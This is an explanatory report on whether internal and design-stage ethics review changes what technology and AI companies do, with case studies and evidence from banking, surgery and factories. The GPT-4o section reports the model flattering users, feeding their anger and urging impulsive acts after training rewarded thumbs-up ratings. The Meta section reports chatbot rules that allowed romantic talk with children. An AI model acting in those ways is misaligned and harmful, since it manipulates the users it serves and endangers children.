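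The participants doubted that their own companies worked like this. Most had no part in deciding which new products to make. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode their choices in favour of more ambitious and riskier ideas. The workshops therefore show that a mixed group can recognise a bad idea early and explain why, provided that board members and investors let it choose.

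### Tying money to review

The panel behind Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review had some influence over grants, because a university institute that funds AI research agreed not to release the money until the researchers had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who set up the review, describe its first year in *ESR*. Universities already review experiments on people, but that process deals with harm to the participants, so it often doesn't cover a project that only trains an algorithm on existing data.

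Researchers had to submit a short statement with their grant application, naming the most serious risks to society and explaining how the design would reduce them. In one invented example, an AI system that helps students stay in education might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The researchers could respond by bringing in a specialist in inclusive education and testing how well the system worked for different groups.

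The institute first judged the applications on scientific merit. A panel of academics from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology, then read the statements for the projects the institute wanted to fund. The panel could point out new risks, recommend collaborators or ask for changes, and it went back and forth with some project teams several times. In rare cases it could also recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

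In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All of the large ones and 29 per cent of the small ones went through at least one round of changes or discussion. Of the researchers who responded to a survey afterwards, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for early review, and the timing probably helped. The researchers hadn't yet collected data or hired anyone, and they wanted the money. The social scientists at Synberc had no such leverage over the biologists.

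Many researchers reported an influence even though the panel sent back fewer than a third of the small proposals. Writing the statement may have made some of them rethink the project before anybody on the panel had read it. Researchers who had a longer exchange with the panel may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

"Influenced the design" could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. The researchers were also telling their own university what they thought of a process that controlled their funding. Bernstein and colleagues had people from outside the panel and the funding programme conduct the follow-up interviews, which should have helped a little. But the study had no comparison group of similar projects funded without a review.

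Several large public funders already ask applicants to describe the wider effects of their work, but asking isn't enough by itself to bring out possible harms. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the wording tends to emphasise public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harms. At Stanford, by contrast, an applicant who left out an obvious risk would probably have to discuss it with the panel before receiving funding.

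Companies don't award grants to their own staff, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest they could tie a review to permission to hire. An AI developer could instead tie it to computing time, which staff need to train a large model.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

The best evidence about what people do, rather than what they say, comes from academic publishing. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI research conferences, can tick a box to flag a paper for ethical concerns. ICLR publishes every submission and review, including those for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) used this archive to examine what authors did after their papers were flagged.

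The researchers collected nearly 48,000 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with a flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later versions of the same projects, which was difficult because authors often change the title, abstract and author list. This produced 446 matched pairs. For each pair, they identified the ethical concern in the original review and checked whether the relevant part of the research had changed.

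| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

Authors did not change their methods or procedures in 83 per cent of cases. In the other 17 per cent, they made changes such as removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or getting approval from an ethics board.

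To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference would choose new reviewers who might not notice it. Three authors agreed to be interviewed. One had rewritten the introduction and summary but barely touched the methods, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation.

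The study has no comparison group either, so it can't show how much the flags changed. Some of the 17 per cent may have improved their methods for other reasons. But authors who abandoned a project because of a flag wouldn't appear among the later versions, so the study may have missed the strongest effects. Some flags were probably mistaken, and researchers might have been right to ignore them.

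The figures of 58 per cent for Stanford's early review and 17 per cent for ICLR's late review don't show that early review worked more than three times as well, because they were measured differently. The Stanford figure is based on what researchers said about themselves, while the ICLR figure is based on outsiders' comparisons of two versions of a paper. The author who accepted several criticisms as fair might well have told a survey that the review had influenced the project. Nobody has checked the Stanford projects in the same way as the ICLR papers, and the Stanford figure might fall a long way if somebody did.

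Peer review also differs from company review in that an academic can take a rejected paper to another conference, while an engineer can't normally take a rejected product to another employer. But the engineer can wait until a reorganisation brings in a new reviewer who doesn't know about the old objection. The ICLR authors seem to have kept their promises only while somebody could hold them to account, so a company should pass unresolved objections from one gate to the next. Nishi and colleagues recommend a similar step for conferences, which could require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence. They also recommend an ethics review before authors collect their data, while the research can still change.

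### What would a convincing test look like?

A convincing test would compare projects that get an early review with similar projects that don't. The simplest way to make the groups similar is to choose at random. A company could keep its usual review before launch for every project and hold a lottery to decide which ones also get a review at the design stage. It could review all of the most dangerous projects early, outside the lottery, so that the experiment wouldn't require leaving a serious risk unexamined.

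Such a test would need many projects. If 10 per cent of projects changed substantially with the usual late review and 20 per cent with an early one, the company would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If early review raised the figure only to 15 per cent, the company would need nearly 700 in each group. Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features a year, so it could probably run such a test. A company that trains two or three very large models a year could not, although it might run a similar test on the many smaller decisions that go into each model.

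A company that doesn't want to choose proposals for review by lottery could give each one a risk score and send everything above 70 to a full review. Proposals that score 69 and 71 should otherwise be nearly identical, so any sharp difference in what happens to them is probably due to the review. This works only if product teams don't know the cut-off, because otherwise they may adjust their answers to stay just below it.

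The researchers and the company also need to agree beforehand what counts as a change. Otherwise the company can choose whichever measure makes the review look good after seeing the results, such as the number of completed forms. Nishi and colleagues' categories would be a good starting point because they separate changes in wording from changes to the work itself, but a test of design-stage review would have to add changes of purpose and stopped projects. Outsiders should compare the original plan with the finished product without knowing which projects had an early review.

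Internal review can change a plan without improving it. Reviewers who know that somebody is counting changes could ask for pointless ones, and a stopped project might have become a useful product. Studies could therefore have independent specialists rate the risks and benefits of each plan before and after review. Counting actual harm would be better, but serious harm is usually too rare and too slow to appear for a study of a few hundred products to measure.

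Finally, researchers need access to the company's records, including plans that never became products. Interviews and published papers tend to miss abandoned projects, where early review may have had its greatest effect. Few companies will want to open these files. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The Deng review suggests that researchers could work inside companies for long periods, which would give them better access but make them more dependent on the company's goodwill. The company should at least agree before the study starts that the researchers can publish whatever they find.

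Even a test with all of these features could underestimate the effect of early review, because engineers in both groups would work for the same company and talk to one another. Once they knew what reviewers objected to, some would leave those things out even of plans that never went to early review. A company could reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole divisions instead of single projects, but it would then need far more projects to get a clear answer.

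## When has review been overridden, and when has it held?

Companies rarely open their files to researchers, so outsiders usually learn how a review went only when somebody leaks a document, a court publishes emails or the reviewers resign. This makes failures much easier to see than successes. Suppose a company's reviewers stop 40 bad plans in a year and executives overrule them on ten others. If half of the overruled cases become public but only one of the stopped plans does, the public will hear of five failures and one success, even though the reviewers prevailed four times out of five. Companies can also distort the picture in the other direction by announcing the successes that flatter them. Individual cases can therefore show how review breaks down, but not how often it does.

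### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when building and training the company's AI. The story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, said the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

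Senior people from several fields reviewed the document and approved it anyway. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and called them errors that contradicted its policies. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that, according to Meta, senior policy staff never really intended to authorise such conversations. That is possible, since people approving 200 pages of examples might miss one they would reject on its own. But Horwitz also said that Meta used the document to train its model, so a mistake in it could go straight into the product.

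Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, opened a US Senate investigation into who had approved the rules and how long they had applied. More details came out through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who had obtained the internal emails and messages described in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

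In January 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots, its head of child safety policy wrote that he didn't think it was defensible to market romantic characters under 18 to adults. The head of global safety agreed that staff should push to block them. According to a summary of a February meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI team had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision.

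Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The state chose which ones to cite, and Meta accused it of cherry-picking. Meta also pointed out that, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-18 characters for romance. He seems to have agreed with the safety staff on those limits but overruled them on parental controls. It isn't clear whether anyone who objected in 2024 later approved the written rules.

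Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 until it could build a new version. In August a judge ordered the company to pay $567 million (*Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), mostly for harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram rather than for its chatbot rules. The judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the decree lasts five years and that Meta will appeal. The court stepped in about two and a half years after Meta's safety staff raised their concerns.

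### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reviewers had a weaker objection to an April 2025 model update, because they could say only that something seemed wrong. After the update, GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several parts of the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery under control.

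Before launch, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

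OpenAI's A/B results were less reassuring than they looked because the tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The company had rewarded the model for pleasing users and then judged it partly by whether users were pleased. The testers were judging something else, so their unease was more useful than another good score would have been, but nobody had given them the power to delay a launch because of it. Reviewers might have caught the problem more easily by examining the new reward before training and asking what besides a good answer earns a thumbs-up.

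OpenAI finished the launch on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. The fault became public quickly because users could see it. OpenAI then published a fairly frank explanation, although it doesn't name who made the decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI seems to have kept this promise at least once, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its behaviour in tests.

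### Axon's Taser drones

Axon makes Taser weapons and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outsiders. According to Kaye's *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*, Axon published the members' names, the board's operating principles and its reports. The board could only advise, but Axon often took its advice. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists several successes, including keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

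The board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used a drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to install Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. Axon's ethics board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Four days after the announcement, nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

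Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that people needed to hear about the idea as part of the debate on school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon paused the programme. By September 2023 it had bought a Belgian drone maker and told The Markup that it was still exploring the idea but had no product to sell. It had also replaced the board with a council that was led by an Axon vice-president and had no public reports on its website.

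Axon's board had most of what advocates of early review recommend. Its members were independent and came from several fields, they saw the plan long before there was a product, and they gave a clear answer. Their advice didn't prevent the announcement, but their resignations led to a pause. After resigning, though, they couldn't use that pressure again or see what Axon was planning next.

### When the company changes the rule

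A company can also avoid a commitment by rewriting it. Anthropic described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Most people took this to mean that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the language of that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory study might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to provide the strongest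 safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had said that the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review the reports only in certain circumstances.

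Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to pay for expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. With any review gate, the more burdensome its requirements are, the stronger the temptation to decide that the project hasn't reached it.

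Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But a footnote in the old policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, so they doubted that it would ever have paused. On balance they prefer an honest weaker policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

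Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits. He thinks companies will be afraid to make ambitious commitments or admit mistakes if people treat every revision as a betrayal.

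Karnofsky is right that a safety policy has to change as its writers learn more. But a promise to pause is valuable because it holds when pausing is hard, and Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the levels where it expected pausing to be hardest. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. A company could make its promises more credible by requiring an independent body to approve any change that weakens them, or by delaying such changes for several months.

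Dropping the promise didn't mean that Anthropic would never slow down, since it later postponed training its next model.

### Withholding Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the general public because of cybersecurity risks. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer limiting a finished product for safety reasons.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that many people see the decision as responsible but argues that it also shows how much depends on "the discretion of a small number of executives". A different chief executive might have released the model. She points out that drug companies run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator, while AI companies mostly test their own products in private. She wants a network of independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding to do the job, rather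 than intelligence officials advised by the industry, an option the White House was then considering.

The details of Anthropic's policy support her argument. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0, published shortly before, no longer mentioned cyber operations. The policy's thresholds therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos. The executives deserve more credit for withholding it, but the decision is less dependable because they could have released it without breaking a rule.

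The decision also came late, after Anthropic had trained the model. It limited who could use Mythos but couldn't remove the risk that someone would steal it or staff would misuse it. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 depended on its leaders in much the same way.

### Checking the checkers

Miles Brundage, one of the nine people who resigned from Axon's board, also worked on policy at OpenAI for years. In January 2026 he launched an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies because, he said, they "kind of write their own rules". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that employees of leading AI companies were among the donors.

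METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has since carried out one of the most thorough outside checks so far, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because safety work may not keep up if AI helps to build its successors faster and faster. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at making two years of progress in one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

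In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

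In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, nobody can say with confidence whether a company has passed a speed-up of two, which is the kind of ambiguity Anthropic complained about in February. A public report should therefore give the range, especially when the company has an interest in being just below the line.

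METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR is fairly independent, though it would lose much of its ability to do this work if the companies stopped cooperating.

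Anthropic could also remove confidential information from what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which important evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees compliance with the scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His defence, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster. This is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence themselves.

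Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's report prompted the statement. But METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report had led to changes. METR (2026) published an updated version of that review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match the changes it had discussed.

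OpenAI's four outside evaluators, which it calls "embedded assessors", have a harder job because they are supposed to check the company's work as it happens. Like Mowshowitz, many researchers think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance.

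These limits affect what an assessor would need to discover a case like Meta's, where the evidence was in staff emails and messages. Few employees are likely to describe a disagreement with their managers if those managers will learn about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That access may be enough to find a technical fault.

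Three OpenAI safety employees said after they were fired that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July hacking of Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

Better access would not settle what happens after an assessor finds a problem. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be obliged to fix the deficiencies, with a clear decision about who is responsible.

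### The case for binding review

Two members of Meta's Oversight Board think AI companies should go further and accept decisions they can't overrule. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with the technology, so companies also need independent bodies that can act faster. Each body should have:

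- the power to make some binding decisions, and a right to a public response when it only gives advice
- funding that the company can't take back
- members from around the world, with fixed terms, whom nobody can remove without good cause
- standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, such as international human rights law
- published decisions, with reasons

They cite their own board's record of more than 200 decisions on whether posts should stay up, which Meta had to follow, and more than 300 recommendations, which were not binding. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations at least in part. Partial adoption could include very limited changes, and the figure doesn't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

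Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board, but criticise how little the public knows about it. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have powers to override the trust that few people understand.

They are defending the kind of institution they belong to, and their best evidence comes from a different kind of decision. Meta can restore a deleted post in minutes at almost no cost, while a veto on training a model could cost a company billions of dollars. An AI review body would also have to judge secret plans, so it couldn't publish its full reasons straight away. A company can also accept binding review of small decisions while keeping control of the large ones. Meta already had the Oversight Board when its staff approved its chatbot rules, but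 the board's binding power covered posts, not chatbot design.

The proposal is strongest for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights or weakening a safety framework. An independent body could rule on a few of these each year without following every project.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could the reviewers stop it? | When did they act? | Who were they? | How did the public find out? |
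|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots | Safety staff couldn't | Around the launch | Employees | Reuters, then a court case |
| GPT-4o update | Testers couldn't | Just before release | Employees | Users noticed, then OpenAI explained |
| Axon's drones | No | Before a pilot | Outsiders chosen by Axon | The company's announcement and the resignations |
| Anthropic's policy change | No outside veto reported | Before the highest thresholds | Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic announced it |
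| Mythos | Yes, the executives could | After training | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic announced it |
| METR's review | No | After the risk report | Outsiders with access from Anthropic | METR's report, with cuts |
| OpenAI's assessors | No | During development, from late 2026 | Outsiders with access from OpenAI | Their reports, after OpenAI checks them for confidential information |

The authority to refuse seems to matter most. The safety staff at Meta, the testers at OpenAI and the board at Axon all raised concerns, but none of them could stop what happened next. Mythos was held back because some of the people who were worried had the power to decide. Such power isn't enough on its own, though, because the people who approved Meta's written rules could presumably have withheld their approval and didn't.

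Early review did not guarantee success either. Axon's board gave its advice earliest and was overridden, while Anthropic's leaders withheld Mythos after they had paid to train it. A company loses little by accepting an early objection, but it can also get around the objection easily because the plan can still change. Axon's board rejected one use of the drones, and the chief executive announced a different use for them. Reviewers who object early therefore need a rule that sends the project back to them if its purpose changes.

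Independence made it easier for reviewers to object publicly, but not to change the decision. Axon's advisers could explain publicly why they were leaving, while the objections of Meta's staff stayed private for two years, until a court released them.

Publicity came too late to prevent any of the three failures, but it changed what the companies did next. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them, OpenAI withdrew its update after users had seen the fault, and Axon halted its programme after the board members had resigned. To get the benefit of publicity before harm occurs, a company could promise to tell its board, and later the public, whenever an executive overrules the reviewers. The executive would then decide knowing that other people will read the reasons.

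## What do better-controlled studies in other fields show about internal review?

Controlled comparisons of internal review are scarce in AI but easier to make in banks, hospitals and factories. These organisations are numerous and fairly alike, and they keep records of losses, deaths or pollution. Governments also sometimes change the rules for them on a known date, which lets researchers compare results before and after. The people in these studies weren't deciding whether to build a new technology, but they were insiders who had to check work that they or their colleagues wanted to proceed with.

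### Risk managers in banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2007. They wanted to know whether companies with strong, independent risk managers avoided the worst losses. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things, mostly from public filings:

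- whether the company had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, who covered the whole business
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

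The index combines the six features using a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to occur together, so the researchers didn't have to decide which mattered most. It includes pay as a rough sign of power, because a risk officer who ranks far below the heads of trading will find it hard to refuse them.

The study's main measure of risk was the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year, about a dozen days. If a company's index was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies), this fall was 5.4 to 13.2 per cent smaller the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7 per cent to between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent, a modest improvement. Companies with a high index before the financial crisis also had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better profits.

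As with technology companies, a bank's general caution could explain both its powerful risk officer and its smaller losses. To try to rule this out, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each year's losses with the previous year's index, so that the risk management came before the losses. They also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture.

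But a company that became more cautious might have strengthened its risk management and cut its losses in other ways at the same time. The researchers therefore looked for something that would push a company to strengthen its risk management without otherwise affecting its losses. They used what other companies of similar size had done between 1998 and 2000, when a financial crisis in Russia and a new US banking law led most of the industry to strengthen its controls. Companies whose peers had strengthened their controls a lot had usually done the same. The link with smaller losses held when the researchers used only the part of a company's index that its peers' behaviour predicted. It also held when they allowed for each company's own past losses.

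This is careful work, but companies of similar size may also face similar pressure from regulators, which could reduce their losses in another way. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that a changing appetite for risk can't explain the whole result. It's also hard to turn the index into advice, because when they tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, comparing each company with itself, neither was significantly linked to the worst losses.

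They also found that the companies with the heaviest losses in 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than the others did, so a bad experience apparently doesn't reliably lead to better review.

### When the law required a risk officer

The companies in that study mostly chose how strong to make their risk management. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed part of that choice by requiring publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer.

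Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement changed how risky the banks were. They compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had them when the law passed. For the committees, they also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports 120 versions of the analysis. Of these, 83 per cent showed no significant difference in risk, 14 per cent showed significantly higher risk, and 3 per cent, about what chance alone would produce, showed significantly lower risk.

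The working paper *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019) found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but those that had to appoint someone to oversee risk did not improve more than those that already had someone in that role.

The two banking studies are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power a risk manager had, while the Dodd-Frank study measured whether the bank had one. A bank can obey the law by appointing a risk officer whom the traders ignore, or directors who can't recognise a serious problem. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, even found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", the tendency to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk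 officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

The White House Accord calls for AI companies to set up similar bodies. If those companies behave like banks, the existence of these bodies will be weak evidence that anything has changed, and an auditor would learn more from the rank and pay of the person in charge.

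### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires an operating team to stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm 19 items aloud, such as the patient's identity, whether someone has given antibiotics, and whether the count of sponges and needles is complete.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals, from a large teaching hospital in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). The death rate fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals adopted checklists. Ontario's health ministry then made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared surgical outcomes in a three-month period before each Ontario hospital adopted a checklist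 with those in a three-month period afterwards (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant.

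Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought perfect compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the compulsory checklist for only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. That result probably exaggerates the checklist's benefit, since staff may be more likely to skip items when a patient is in serious danger.

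The eight hospitals also had much more help than Ontario's. Each had a local leader, support from its managers, feedback on its own weak points, and a visit from the research team. Ontario didn't require team training, although 97 of its hospitals ran some kind of special programme.

Alternatively, the checklist may never have done as much as the first study suggested. That study had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but everyone at the eight hospitals could have known about the project. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

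Ontario also had less harm to prevent, because about 60 per cent of its operations were day cases, against about 10 per cent in the eight hospitals. Lower initial risk can't be the whole explanation, though, because complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent even at the four hospitals in rich countries.

The Ontario result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The data are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the checklists caused the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, they prevented about 60 deaths in three months. Some people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected in Longwoods, a health policy publisher, that the study's method was poor and its conclusions could harm patients.

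All of these explanations could be partly true. A technology company should probably worry most about the reported 98 per cent, because its own count of completed reviews could be just as misleading.

### Factories that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made manufacturing plants review their own production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. The states didn't tell plants which chemicals to cut or by how much. Governments have taken a similar approach to food safety and chemical accidents, two of the cases examined in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The state laws are closer to design-stage review than the bank rules or the checklist, because a plant has to examine how it makes something as well as what it emits.

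Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants across the country. Plants that had to write a plan cut their total toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing an ingredient instead of treating the waste.

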